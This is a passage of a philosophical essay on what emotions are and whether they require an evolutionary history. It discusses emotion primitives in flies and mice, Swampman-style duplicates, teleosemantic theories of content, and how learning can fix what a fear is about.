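In mice, researchers can look for the primitives in the brain itself. Adolphs cites models of the hypothalamus in which the activity of a group of neurons during aggression forms a *line attractor*. The activity behaves roughly like a ball in a level gutter. A ball pushed up the side rolls back to the bottom, but one pushed along the gutter stays in its new position. If that position represents how aggressive the mouse is, the brain can hold many different levels of aggression after the provocation ends. In rodents, the signalling molecules oxytocin and vasopressin seem to help the activity last.

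Defensive behaviour in mice also comes in degrees. One midbrain region accumulates evidence as a dark shape looms overhead. Another receives that signal, and when the signal crosses a threshold, the mouse freezes or runs, depending on how near it is to shelter. The Simons Foundation's *Rediscovering Emotion in the Brain* (2018) treats freezing, fleeing and fighting as points on one scale. On that view, an increase in a single quantity can change which behaviour occurs, so a researcher who measured only freezing might think that a mouse had become less afraid when it began to run.

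### Between a reflex and a decision

In *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings*, Adolphs and Andler extend the four primitives into a longer, provisional list. Emotions also show *global coordination*, engaging the whole organism so that heart rate, hormones, muscles and attention change together. They show *automaticity*, interrupting other activities without a decision, though people can partly control them. And their expression often communicates something to other animals. Even a male fruit fly raises both wings at a rival but extends and vibrates one wing to court a female.

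Adolphs and Andler think the best single mark of an emotion may be *semiflexibility*, which combines persistence, generalization and automaticity. A reflex links one kind of input to one kind of output in a brief, fixed time. Deliberate thought has no preset limit on its inputs, outputs or duration. An emotion falls between the two. A few kinds of stimuli trigger it innately, and many more can come to trigger it through learning. It lasts for a limited time and leads to a limited range of actions. Adolphs and Andler compare this to early AI programs that followed a "script" for visiting a restaurant, which could fit many restaurants but not every situation.

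Semiflexibility would be useful to an animal in danger. No single fixed reaction works in every circumstance, as Scarantino noted, but considering every possible response to a charging tiger would take too long. Semiflexibility also helps researchers compare emotions, since sadness usually lasts longer than fear, and describe some disorders, in which an emotion is triggered by things that shouldn't trigger it or lasts too long. But Adolphs and Andler admit that nobody knows what limits this flexibility. A practised driver's habits are also fairly automatic and limited in range, so researchers can't identify emotions by semiflexibility alone and also need features such as valence.

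### Hunger, moods and a nervous vacuum cleaner

Hunger has all four primitives. It persists until the animal eats, comes in degrees, is usually unpleasant and changes many kinds of behaviour. In flies it makes taste neurons respond more strongly to sugar. Anderson and Adolphs note that some researchers call hunger a "homeostatic emotion", but Adolphs now excludes it from the emotions, along with thirst and pain, because it isn't about anything in the environment.

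The four primitives are not enough to justify this exclusion. Adolphs and Andler criticise theories that start from feelings because pain and hunger also have valence and motivate behaviour, so it is hard to see what makes a feeling emotional. The same objection applies to the primitives. Adolphs's more recent list contains a possible answer, a type of representation that both describes a situation and directs action, as an alarm call might mean both "there is a hawk" and "take cover". Hunger motivates eating but perhaps does not represent a situation in the environment. This requirement can't be too strict about what counts as the environment, though, because a man may be terrified by a lump under his own skin, and people can be afraid in dreams.

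It also isn't clear how long a state can persist before it counts as a mood rather than an emotion. Adolphs excludes moods because they aren't phasic, meaning they don't come and go in distinct episodes. Yet Anderson and Adolphs use long-lasting anxiety and depression to illustrate persistence. Persistence helps distinguish an emotion from a reflex, but too much of it suggests a mood.

The crayfish's wariness may generalize too widely to count as an emotion about something in particular. After being shocked, the crayfish is wary even in a maze where nothing has happened to it. This is good evidence of generalization, but it also makes it hard to say what the wariness is about. The same doubt applies to honeybees, which respond to an ambiguous smell as though it were more likely to be bad after they have been vigorously shaken. Anderson and Adolphs cite this as generalization across contexts,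 but Adolphs later says that such effects on decisions often come from moods or other affective states.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner stores a single number called "alarm". Bumps, loud noises and the edge of a staircase all raise the number, which otherwise falls gradually, as the alarm does in the fly model. As the number rises, the robot slows down, then stops cleaning, then retreats to its dock with its warning light flashing. The number persists, comes in degrees, has many triggers and many effects, and makes the robot withdraw. An engineer who changed it would change all these effects together, so it also passes the test for a central state.

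Hardly anyone would say that this robot is afraid. Anderson and Adolphs argue that programming a robot to imitate emotional behaviour doesn't give it a central emotion state, but this robot does more than imitate, because the number controls what it does. They could reply that they call the features building blocks of emotion, not sufficient conditions. The robot doesn't learn new triggers, and its alarm coordinates very little because the robot can do very little. This reply seems right, but it also applies to flies. Finding these features in an animal shows that its behaviour is more than a reflex, but doesn't settle how much more is needed for an emotion. *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* accordingly presents the full set of features as gradually assembled by evolution.

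Another response is to stop asking which of these states are emotions. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux avoids the word "emotion" for other animals and instead studies "survival circuits", neural systems that deal with many kinds of challenges. This makes the boundary between fear and hunger less important, but it doesn't help define emotion.

### Surprise and awe

The features on the list may not be jointly sufficient for emotion, and they don't all seem to be necessary. A woman who finds her keys in the fridge may be surprised for only a second or two, and her surprise may be neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Adolphs and Andler can allow for this, because they expect an emotion to have most of the features on their list, not all of them. Surprise still comes in degrees, has many triggers, interrupts what the person is doing and shows on her face.

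Awe at a piece of music is harder to classify. Anderson and Adolphs thought that awe and other emotions that may be unique to humans had all the general features of emotion. Adolphs and Andler are less sure about awe caused by music, which may lack some of those features and has no obvious adaptive role. They suggest that if it lacks both those features and an adaptive role, the only reason to call it an emotion is how it feels, and they are inclined to say that it may not be one.

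Musical awe may have the features, however. It can build with the music, outlast the final chord, bring on tears and make a listener forget what he was about to say. It most clearly lacks a known contribution to survival, which is not one of the four primitives. If Adolphs and Andler excluded it for that reason, they would be using a different standard from the one they apply to flies, whose behaviour researchers can score without first establishing what the state is good for.

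### Are the features only common sense?

Adolphs and Andler invite critics to name a state that everyone agrees is an emotion but that lacks most of the features on their list. Such a state would be hard to find because they compiled the list by examining states that people already agree are emotions. In his comment on their article, Scarantino objects that the features are "folk psychological platitudes", things that everyone already believes about emotions. He finds this odd because Adolphs and Andler want to learn what mental states are from the best future science, not from common sense.

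Scarantino thinks the everyday category of emotion is too varied for interesting scientific generalisations to hold across it. He recommends several theories, each covering a narrower kind of state. One might cover brief, intense states that are triggered by simple pattern-matching, occur in many species and depend on dedicated circuits deep in the brain. Another might cover milder, longer states that depend on language and occur only in humans. A woman's fear of a snake at her feet might fall under the first theory, and her fear of losing her pension under the second. He thinks scientists should use common sense only to pick out what to study, like astronomers, who had no duty to preserve what people believed about the stars.

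Adolphs and Andler reply that their list has considerable scientific support and that they expect to revise it. They also doubt that there are many platitudes about emotions. Everyone knows that a person who expects rain and wants to stay dry will take an umbrella, but they can think of few similar rules for emotions. This is unconvincing, since everyone also knows that frightened people tend to run away and that anger fades. A better defence is that a platitude can lead to a discovery. People could guess from common sense that fear outlasts its cause, but not that a fly stays off its food for longer after more shadows pass over it, or how a mouse's hypothalamus could keep aggression steady.

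Adolphs and Andler reply to the case for separate theories that duration and intensity are continuous, so brief and lasting emotions may just occupy different places on the same scales. But water's temperature is also continuous, and ice and steam still behave differently enough to need partly different theories. Deciding whether emotions are similar requires evidence about how they cluster. Scarantino's other contrast is also hard to treat as a difference of degree, because a fear that depends on understanding what a pension is seems to need a different mechanism from one that a looming shape can cause.

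### Choosing features from evolved animals

All the uncontroversial examples of emotion come from animals that evolved. *Animal emotion* (2018) describes how researchers generally pick out key features of human emotions, define "emotion" by those features, and look for them in other species. One might suspect that this procedure builds evolution into the definition, even though the list of features never mentions it.

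Choosing evolved examples doesn't make evolution part of the definition. People first studied flight in birds, bats and insects, but aeroplanes can fly even though they didn't evolve. Researchers can likewise check for all four primitives in a fly without knowing anything about its ancestors. But a list based on animals could include something incidental to them, just as a definition of flight that required flapping would wrongly exclude aeroplanes.

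Persistence might be incidental to emotion, as flapping is to flight. Anderson and Adolphs suggest that it could result naturally from the way neurons accumulate evidence, and Adolphs and Andler accept that some of their features may arise from physical constraints on brains. A differently built system might stop being alarmed the instant a threat disappeared. But persistence is also useful for a reason unrelated to neurons, since a predator that has gone out of sight may still be close by. Along similar lines, Adolphs argues that an engineer who wanted a form of control faster than deliberation and more flexible than reflexes would arrive at much the same features. This argument is a better basis for a definition meant to cover more than animals, because it gives a reason for each feature instead of reporting what animals have in common.

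The primitives are less useful for telling which emotion an animal has. Fear and anger can both be intense, lasting and negative, and Gibson and colleagues say only that the fly's state is "possibly analogous to fear". Gibson adds that flies' emotions, if they have any, are probably not the same as ours because their evolutionary history is so different. Researchers would need to know what the state helps the fly deal with before calling it fear. Adolphs and Andler would look for that in the state's origins. But researchers could also release flies among living predators and see whether the ones that respond to shadows are harder to catch.

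## Would an exact duplicate with no past have emotions?

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into a physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, leaves the swamp, seems to greet Davidson's friends, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles. Nobody notices a difference, but Davidson held that Swampman can't recognise anybody, because it has never met anybody, and that it has no thoughts and means nothing by the sounds it makes.

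Three years earlier, Millikan had imagined a cosmic accident producing an exact double of her reader. She wrote that the double would have no beliefs or intentions, and "no fears, and no hopes", because its evolutionary history would be wrong. In *On Swampkinds* (1996), Millikan points out that Davidson's reason was the replica's lack of a personal past, while hers was its lack of ancestors.

Suppose that lightning makes a duplicate of the hiker at the moment she sees the grizzly bear. The duplicate stands a few metres from her, facing the same bear. Its heart races, it stops thinking about lunch and it starts to back away. Someone who thinks that it is afraid can argue against any definition that makes evolutionary history essential to fear:

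1. The hiker is afraid.
2. The duplicate is physically exactly like her and is in the same situation.
3. Anything physically exactly like a frightened person, in the same situation, is afraid.
4. So the duplicate is afraid.
5. The duplicate has no evolutionary history.
6. So fear doesn't require an evolutionary history.

Almost all the disagreement is about premise 3. Physical likeness doesn't guarantee every kind of likeness, since the duplicate exactly matches a woman who has parents, a birthday and a native language, but has none of these itself. So a defender of the premise has to think that being afraid is more like having a fast pulse than like having a native language. Adolphs and Andler, who deny that a duplicate would have emotions, have to reject the premise, and so does Millikan.

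### Does the duplicate belong to our kind?

Millikan worries that the dispute over Swampman might be only about words. William James described campers arguing about whether a man had gone round a squirrel that kept to the far side of a tree trunk. They agreed about where the man and the squirrel had been, but hadn't noticed that "go round" has two senses. Millikan thinks anyone who takes a side on Swampman has to show that this dispute is different.

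She tries to show it with the idea of a *real kind*, a group whose members resemble each other for a good reason, so that people can learn about the rest by examining a few. Dissecting one frog teaches a student about frogs in general, because frogs get their genes from earlier frogs and selection weeds out harmful changes. Humans are a real kind for the same reason. Davidson and Swampman also form a real kind, but they are united by their identical inner constitution. Davidson belongs to both kinds, but that doesn't make Swampman human, just as a woman who belongs to a choir and a chess club doesn't make the other singers chess players.

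Millikan considers the reply that humans generally salivate, so Davidson probably does, and so Swampman probably does too. She accepts the inference but says that the connection between humans in general and Swampman is only logical, because no process makes chance duplicates resemble humans in general. She concludes that Swampman's states fall outside human psychology. She also holds that its brain isn't supposed to do anything, so thinking is no more its function than making good soup for cannibals, if it would do that.

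This is a good argument that the duplicate isn't human, but a weaker one that it isn't afraid. If the hiker's pulse takes twenty minutes to settle after the bear leaves, we can predict the same of the duplicate, and on Millikan's own account the prediction has a sound basis. She therefore needs a reason to classify emotions only by historical kind, and the one she gives is that nothing empirical follows from a purely functional definition unless it is tied to the species whose bodies perform the function. But the demands of a task can sometimes support predictions without shared ancestry. The wings of birds and aeroplanes, for example, both lose lift if they tilt too steeply. Similar generalisations may hold for anything that has to avoid danger, and the duplicate's lack of ancestors alone doesn't rule them out.

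### Do imaginary cases count?

Papineau gives a different reply in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001). He defends teleosemantics, the view that what a state represents depends on its function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, proponents usually mean a function acquired through natural selection or a similar process. Papineau compares the theory to the discovery that water is H2O. People first picked out water as the clear, tasteless, drinkable liquid, and chemists later found out which substance that was. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a different substance, XYZ, that looks and tastes the same. XYZ doesn't refute chemistry, because chemists only claim to have found what plays the role of water in the actual world. Similarly, Papineau says, our beliefs and desires could be selected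 states even if unselected states could play the same roles in an imaginary swamp.

He thinks whether Swampman has beliefs depends on how the word "belief" works, and the same would go for "fear". The duplicate isn't afraid if "fear" names the particular kind of state that plays the role of fear in the actual world, but it is afraid if "fear" names whatever plays that role in the situation under discussion, or the role itself. A historical theory of actual fears could be true on any of these readings.

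Papineau had earlier accepted that Swampman has no beliefs or desires. Then a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked him whether it would be all right to kill and eat swamp people. Papineau thought it clearly wouldn't be. He argues that our moral concern depends on the role a state plays rather than on what fills that role, just as someone dying of thirst would be glad of a pool of XYZ. Likewise, anyone who saw the duplicate trembling in front of the bear ought to help it, whatever their theory of fear.

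This reply protects historical theories but weakens the argument from history, which has to show that nothing unselected could be fear, not just that every fear so far has been a selected state. Papineau also grants that actual counterexamples, unlike imaginary ones, would be a real threat if there were enough of them. Language models are actual, so if some of them had unselected states that played the role of fear, they would be a problem for the theory in a way that Swampman isn't.

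Evolution may have produced real cases of this problem. The first animal to freeze at the sight of a predator did so before selection had given freezing a function. Its descendants behaved the same way, but on a strict selected-effects definition only the descendants were afraid. Evolution rarely produces a whole emotion in one step, but a smaller step would raise the same question.

Sebastián (2016), in *Functions and mental representation*, describes a person who lacks the right ancestry but whom existing techniques could in principle produce. A random number generator produces a string of 0s and 1s, which a computer reads in pairs as the four bases of DNA. A machine then builds the DNA, and someone puts it into a suitable cell. The result would almost never survive, but by luck it might be a human-like baby, whom Sebastián calls Randoman. He contrasts Randoman with Dollyman, whom scientists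 make from a copy of Davidson's DNA. Dollyman's traits have functions because they are copied from Davidson's, but Randoman's aren't copied from anyone's. Yet Randoman grows up like anyone else, finds a boyfriend and might get a PhD. If someone proposed painful experiments on Randoman, arguing that a person with his origins can't feel anything, Sebastián thinks few people would approve.

The human genome has about three billion bases, so the chance of producing any particular genome in this way is one in a number with about 1.8 billion digits. Sebastián replies that improbability is irrelevant. Suppose a possible girl's parents would have met only if one of them had won the lottery ten years in a row. That wouldn't change what we think about her mind. Papineau could still answer that Randoman doesn't exist.

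Sebastián has a better argument, which doesn't depend on how likely Randoman is. It is about representation, but it also applies to fear. When Randoman meets a bear, he is in some state that makes him run. The hiker, who differs from him only in ancestry, is in the same state. If that state fully explains why he runs, it also fully explains why she does, and her ancestry adds nothing. A selected-effects theorist can answer that her ancestry still helps to explain why humans are capable of fear. But a biologist can use that history to explain fear without making it part of the definition.

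Randoman is a problem only for theories that require evolutionary selection. Theories like Garson's also count selection among neurons, so Randoman's brain could have acquired functions as he grew up and learned.

### What makes fears alike?

Papineau had earlier left Swampman's case open, but in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences* (2022) he says that Swampman "definitely wouldn't represent". He was answering the philosopher Peter Schulte, who had argued in 2020 that past selection doesn't stand to representation as H2O stands to water. Water's chemical structure makes it water because it explains how water behaves, which the fact that water covers 71 per cent of the Earth doesn't do. According to Schulte, past selection doesn't explain how a mental state behaves now. He thinks the state's present structure explains it, and Swampman has the same structure.

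Papineau answers that the essence of a kind explains why certain features go together across its members, not how any one member comes to have them. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have keen senses, large mouths or beaks and the ability to swoop. These features go together because selection in each lineage favoured them for catching insects in flight. Papineau says much the same about representation, which evolved separately many times. Animals that represent things can typically, for example, recognise an object under varied conditions and adjust their responses through learning. He thinks a shared kind of selection explains why such abilities go together, and is therefore the essence of representation.

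This answers Schulte's objection, but it has an awkward consequence. Papineau says that nothing can be an aerial insectivore unless selection of this kind shaped it, so a swallow that formed by chance and spent its life catching flies would not be one. Most people would surely say that it was, despite its very odd origin. Selection could explain why aerial insectivores are alike without being what makes each of them an aerial insectivore.

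Emotions may also be alike because they solve the same problem, and natural selection is only one way of reaching the solution. This would follow if Adolphs is right that an engineer who needed the same kind of control would arrive at much the same features. On this view, the duplicate would still have those features by chance, but a well-designed machine would have them because they solve the problem.

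Philosophers can also use Swampman without assuming that it belongs to any of our kinds. Biologists study how toads recognise prey by showing them cardboard cut-outs, which aren't prey but help to show which features of real prey matter to the toad. A more recent argument uses Swampman in a similar way, removing history to see whether explanations in cognitive science still work. If one laboratory studied Davidson and another studied Swampman, without either team knowing which it had, both could presumably explain how their subject remembers things and finds his way around, using the same models and the same talk of representations. If so, those explanations never relied on selection.

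Scarantino made a similar point about why a duplicate would run from a bear. If one team studied the hiker and another studied her duplicate, their answers would differ only on questions about the past, such as why their subject is capable of fear, and perhaps on whether a given reaction was a malfunction. This is a strong reason to keep history out of a definition meant for explaining behaviour, though not out of one meant for evolutionary biology.

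### Five parts of fear

The duplicate might have some parts of fear and lack others. The table compares a theory in which present causal roles are enough with one in which functions and content both depend on selection.

| Part of the hiker's fear | Present roles are enough | Functions and content need selection |
|---|---|---|
| Racing heart | Shared | Shared, but without a function |
| Urge to flee | Shared | Shared as a pattern of control, but without the function of reaching safety |
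| Feeling | Shared, if feeling depends only on the present brain and body | Shared, unless feeling is a kind of representation |
| Being about danger | Shared, at least in a loose sense | Missing |
| Being mistaken if the bear is harmless | Shared, if the theory has its own standard of error | Missing |

The racing heart is the easiest case, since a heart-rate monitor would give the same reading for the original person and the duplicate. The urge to flee has the same control precedence in both, because it interrupts the same plans and prepares the same muscles. Sebastián notes that many philosophers think feeling depends only on a person's present physical state. But the philosopher Fred Dretske thought experience consists in representing things, and accepted that Swampman would have none.

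It is harder to say whether the duplicate's state is about danger. The conference paper *Teleosemantics and Swampman* compares Swampman's brain to a rock that happens to have the same shape as Davidson's house. Someone could use the rock as a model of the house, but it isn't supposed to match anything. The paper allows Swampman a looser, "pragmatic" content, which we assign by seeing what its brain states match and what it applies them to. By that standard, the duplicate's state is about the bear. If the hiker is also afraid for her brother further up the trail, the duplicate is in a matching state, but it is less clear whether that state is about him, because the duplicate has never had any contact with him.

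Suppose the bear is really a man in a costume. The hiker has made a mistake. According to *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, the duplicate can't have made one, because nothing in its past determines whether its state stands for bears or for large brown shapes. Millikan adds that we can't settle this by listing what the duplicate would do in other circumstances unless we can say which circumstances count. In a forest full of actors in good bear costumes, it would run from all of them. A causal-role theorist might reply that the duplicate would calm down if the man took off his mask. That is some evidence that it had mistaken him for a bear, but the theorist would still have to explain why circumstances in which the mask comes off should matter more than those in which it stays on.

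Even if the duplicate's state represents nothing, we can conclude that the duplicate isn't afraid only if fear has to represent something. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* denies that beliefs and desires have to. On its theory, the brain builds a model of its surroundings and uses it both to track how things are and to work out how they should be, given the animal's needs. Beliefs differ from desires in how the brain is using the model. Swampman's brain uses its model in both ways, so he can have beliefs and desires without any content that could be true or false.

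A similar claim about fear seems at least as plausible. Motivational theorists can identify fear by the urge to get away and by how that urge takes control. Evaluative theorists can't count the duplicate's state as fear, because a state without content is neither a judgment nor a perception that the bear is dangerous. Scarantino's definition would also exclude the duplicate, but because nothing selected its control system for reaching safety.

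### A minute, a day, a year

The duplicate soon acquires a past. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes the philosopher Nicholas Shea's view that Swampman's states have no settled content at first but acquire it as Swampman interacts with the world and learns from feedback. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that Shea counts the result of a behaviour as a success if results of that kind helped to create or reinforce the disposition to behave that way. The reinforcement can come from natural selection, learning, or the behaviour's contribution to the individual's persistence.

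After a minute, the duplicate has backed away and the bear has lost interest. Backing away may have kept the duplicate alive, which might be enough for Shea's account to begin to apply, but it has hardly had time to learn anything. After a day, it has jumped at a dozen rustling bushes, found no bears and begun to ignore the sound, so feedback has started to shape what frightens it. After a year, it may have learned to fear one neighbour's dog and trust another's. If it then mistakes the gentle dog for the fierce one, Shea can say that it is wrong.

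On a theory that recognises only evolutionary selection, the year makes no difference to whether the duplicate has emotions. Millikan's derived functions don't change this, because the duplicate's learning mechanism has no function to pass on to the fears it produces.

If fear requires content, Shea's view has the odd result that the duplicate may run from a bear today exactly as it will next year, but be afraid only next year. The view also implies that its fear may not begin on any particular day. The result is much less odd if fear doesn't require content, because the duplicate is then afraid from the start, and only what it is afraid of becomes more definite.

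*Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a forum post, explores another way to give Swampman thoughts from the start. It distinguishes things that some process has actually optimised from things that merely have the structure such a process would produce. Swampman's thoughts have that structure immediately, but if structure is enough, then gas particles that drift for an instant into the shape "1+1=2" seem to mean something too. Requiring an actual process excludes the gas pattern, which just falls apart, and the post suggests that Swampman's own brain would soon supply such a process by improving its thoughts as he looked around.

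### A trained network written by chance

Unlike people, software is routinely copied exactly. A neural network stores what it has learned in numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) suggests that this gives the weights functions, much as natural selection gives functions to organs. It notes one important difference between the two processes, since mutations are random whereas training adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces errors.

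Suppose this suggestion is right, and a random number generator happens to write out exactly the same weights as a trained network. Given the same inputs and settings, the two networks would produce the same outputs, and no test on their files could show which one had been trained. An ordinary copy of the trained network is like Dollyman, because it inherits its history from the original. The randomly generated network is like Randoman as a newborn. If training had given the original a state with the selected-effects function of fear, every copy would have that state too, but the randomly generated network would not.

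The hiker's duplicate starts learning immediately, but engineers often keep a network's weights fixed while people use it. With fixed weights, the chance-made network could answer questions for a year without learning anything that might give its states functions. If people kept it because its answers were good and deleted other random networks whose answers were bad, they would be selecting it. So would anyone who found it by searching through random lists of numbers for one that worked. For the network to have no history of selection at all, someone would have to come across it by accident.

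## Can learning fix what an emotion is about?

Many people learn to fear things their distant ancestors never met, such as dentists' drills and turbulence on aeroplanes, and each of these fears is about something. Teleosemantic theories explain what a state is about by its function, but their supporters disagree about how much of that function learning can supply. Premise 2 of the argument from history says that only evolutionary selection can give a state a function, so it is false if learning can do this without help from evolution.

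### A frog, a fly and a black dot

A frog shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, which is usually a fly but may be a shadow. On the simplest theory, a state in the frog's visual system represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this theory fails because, if a shadow causes the state, then the state represents shadows as well as flies, and the frog can never be wrong.

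Teleosemantics makes room for error by asking what the state is supposed to match. On Millikan's version, the answer depends on the system that uses the state, which she calls its *consumer*. The content can be worked out in three steps:

1. Identify the consumer and its function. Here it is the prey-catching system, which has the function of feeding the frog.
2. Consider the past occasions on which this system fed frogs, and so helped to cause its own selection.
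3. Ask how the state had to match the world on those occasions for the system to succeed.

Ancestral frogs got fed only when there was food where they snapped, so the state that makes a frog snap represents food. When a frog snaps at a shadow, the state is false. *Teleosemantics* gives the same kind of account of monkeys' alarm calls. Monkeys run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm and look up when they hear an eagle alarm, and each call is true when the response it prompts would help them survive.

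Neander thinks the frog's state represents something small, dark and moving, because that is what the visual system responds to. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, and according to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the consensus seems to be that nobody has a convincing solution. The same choice arises for fear. Suppose a mouse freezes when a researcher passes a paddle over it. The mouse's state is accurate if it represents a looming shape, but mistaken if it represents danger. On Millikan's method it represents danger, because freezing protected earlier mice only when a predator was there.

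Her method can also give odd results. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined colour-blind creatures called kimu, in which a mutation produces a pleasant brain state in response to red. The kimu start climbing a hill every morning to enjoy the sunrise or some red flowers, and so avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection favours the mutation only because it keeps the kimu away from the snorf. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf, although the kimu may never have seen one and would join a pack of snorf around a red flag. Millikan accepts this result. Anyone who applies her method to emotions must also accept that a pleasure can be about something the creature feeling it has never noticed.

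### A dog bites a child

*Building Belief* (Stich 1990) summarises a 1988 book in which Dretske gave learning a much larger role. One event *indicates* another if the first would not have happened without the second, as smoke indicates fire. An indicator becomes a representation when it acquires the function of indicating. The metal strip in a thermostat has that function because a designer put it there to indicate the temperature, but conditioning can also give an indicator this function, without a designer. A rat learns to press a bar when a light comes on, because pressing it then brings food. Through this learning, a state in the rat begins to cause pressing because it indicates the light. That state now has the function of indicating the light, so it represents the light.

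Dretske's account would treat a learned fear in a similar way. Suppose a toddler has seen dogs from her pushchair but has never had to do anything about them. A state in her visual system, D, occurs when a dog is in view. D indicates dogs if nothing else near her home looks like one, but it has no effect on whether she stays or leaves. She also has an alarm state that makes her pull away when sudden pain or a loud noise sets it off.

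She reaches out to a neighbour's dog and it bites her. The pain sets off her alarm while D is active, and from then on D sets off the alarm by itself. D still indicates dogs, but now it makes her run indoors.

On Dretske's account, D now represents dogs because learning gave it control over her running, and did so because D indicated dogs. So if a goat behind a hedge activates D, D misrepresents the goat as a dog. Dretske also separates two causes of her behaviour. The goat triggers her running today, while the bite explains why D makes her run rather than hold out her hand.

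But D doesn't represent danger. Most dogs are harmless, so D never indicated danger in Dretske's strict sense.

Stich doubts that the account can determine what a state is about, even in a dog. In his example, Clyde fumbles with the door lock when he is drunk, then beats his dog, Fido. Fido has learned to hide in the basement when he hears the fumbling. His state indicates the sound, the fumbling, Clyde's drunkenness, Clyde's nasty mood and the fact that Fido will get a beating unless he hides. Stich sees no way to decide which of these the state has the function of indicating.

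One could answer, in Millikan's spirit, that the state represents a coming beating, because only that made hiding worthwhile. This is sensible, but it relies on what made hiding useful, not on what the state reliably indicated. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, concludes that Dretske's attempt to get representation out of reliable correlation and function fails, though he thinks the failure points towards a better theory. Fear is an especially bad fit for strict indication, because a useful alarm often goes off when there is no danger. Clyde, for example, presumably also fumbles sometimes when he is sober and carrying shopping. Millikan requires only that the state matched the world often enough for its consumer to benefit.

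### New triggers and new functions

The bite could have given the toddler's alarm state a new trigger without changing its function, as when someone connects another sensor to a burglar alarm. Or it could have given the state a new function, responding to dogs. We can tell these apart by what would count as a mistake. In the table, we assume that D has acquired the function of indicating dogs and that the alarm state still has the function of responding to danger.

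| What activates D | Is D correct? | Is her fear correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A fierce dog | Yes | Yes |
| A gentle old dog | Yes | No |
| A tame goat behind a hedge | No | No |
| An angry boar at dusk | No | Yes |

Most people would say that her fear of the gentle dog is mistaken. It would be correct if the alarm state had acquired the function of responding to dogs, which suggests that the state has kept its old function and only gained a trigger. An emotion's *formal object* is the property it implicitly ascribes to its target, such as danger for fear or loss for sadness. In this example, learning determines which animals she takes to be dangerous, but it doesn't change fear's formal object.

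Learning can also produce a function that has nothing to do with danger. Suppose a few years later the girl sees a dog at the school gate and cries, and her father takes her home. If she keeps crying at the gate on later days, when the dog is gone, because crying gets her taken home, the crying has a new function. But it may no longer express fear, so this isn't a clear case of learning changing what fear is about.

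### Gut feelings about danger

Prinz's *Gut Reactions* (2004) applies teleosemantics to emotions. Like William James, Prinz thinks an emotion is a perception of changes in the body. But he denies that it represents those changes. A driver similarly learns about the fuel by watching the needle on a gauge. Hutto's *Truly Enactive Emotion* quotes Prinz's definition of a mental representation as a state that "has been set up to be set off by something". Either learning or evolution can do the setting up. Fear registers a racing heart, but it represents danger because its function is to detect danger. Prinz argues that if fear represented only the racing heart, it would give no survival advantage, and it would make no sense for frightened people to run from anything except their own hearts.

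This also explains how emotions can misrepresent a person's situation. For example, alcohol, music or even pulling a sad face can make someone sad when she has lost nothing.

Prinz uses causation to explain which particular thing an emotion is about. A widow's sadness represents loss, but it is about her husband's death only in the sense that his death caused it. This seems too simple, because an emotion can have causes that it isn't about. A man who has slept badly may be angry with his brother over a trivial remark that he would normally ignore. Lack of sleep is a large part of the cause, but his anger is about his brother. Prinz could reply that an emotion is about only whatever set it off, but the toddler's goat set off a fear that seems to be about a dog.

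Prinz uses learning to extend his theory to emotions that evolution may not have supplied. He suggests that experience can recalibrate an existing bodily response to a new kind of situation. Guilt, for example, might be a form of sadness recalibrated to harm that one has done. Here it is harder to tell whether learning has added a trigger or a function. If guilt is still a detector of loss, a man who feels guilty about cheating a stranger he'll never meet again is mistaken, because he has lost nothing. If his guilt is correct, as most people would think, learning has given the bodily response a new formal object. Prinz needs the second reading if guilt is to be a different emotion from sadness.

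Scarantino gives emotions a second kind of content, so that fear both represents danger and directs the person to avoid it. Millikan's example of a signal that does both is a beaver slapping the water with its tail, which means that there is danger and directs the other beavers to dive. A belief is mistaken if it doesn't match the world, whereas a desire is unsatisfied until the world changes to match it. Fear resembles both, because it is mistaken if there is no danger and unsatisfied until the person is safe. Hufendiek, in *Embodied Emotions*, likewise describes emotions as action-oriented representations.

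The second kind of content explains why detecting danger should move anyone to act, which Prinz's theory leaves open. It also fits learned fears well. Once the toddler's alarm responds to dogs, she doesn't have to learn separately that she should get away from them. She may only have to learn how, for example by crossing the road.

### Relief as a teacher

In *Functions for Representation*, Shea treats both evolution and learning as sources of function. A system produces an outcome *robustly* if it does so in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. Shea calls such an outcome a *task function* if a designer intended it, or if producing it in the past helped to stabilise it through natural selection, learning from feedback or the individual's own survival.

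The three processes often work together. A mountain chickadee returns to food it has hidden because selection favoured birds that did so, because finding food has rewarded this bird before, and because eating has kept it alive. But each process is enough on its own. If Shea is right that learning from feedback can stabilise a behaviour whatever evolutionary function the feedback has, premise 2 is false.

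The processes can also conflict. A rat that learns to press a lever to stimulate the reward centres of its own brain acquires a new task function, although pressing the lever does not help it survive. The girl's fear of dogs may be a milder case. Natural selection presumably favoured escaping animals that were about to bite. The girl herself learned first from the bite, which punished her for staying near a dog, and Shea allows that a single episode can be enough for learning. After that, relief rewarded her each time she left.

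The bite and the relief support different functions. If the bite stabilised the girl's avoidance, the function of the avoidance is to keep her from getting bitten. If relief has kept it going for years, its function may just be to get her away from dogs, because leaving a gentle dog is as much of a relief as leaving a fierce one. Feedback can make a state be about danger only if the feedback differs depending on whether there was danger. In a phobia it mostly doesn't, so an account based only on recent learning may imply that the girl succeeds every time she flees a harmless dog. A theorist who wants to call her fear mistaken has to give more weight to the bite, or to evolution. Shea accepts that representations explain less when the three processes diverge.

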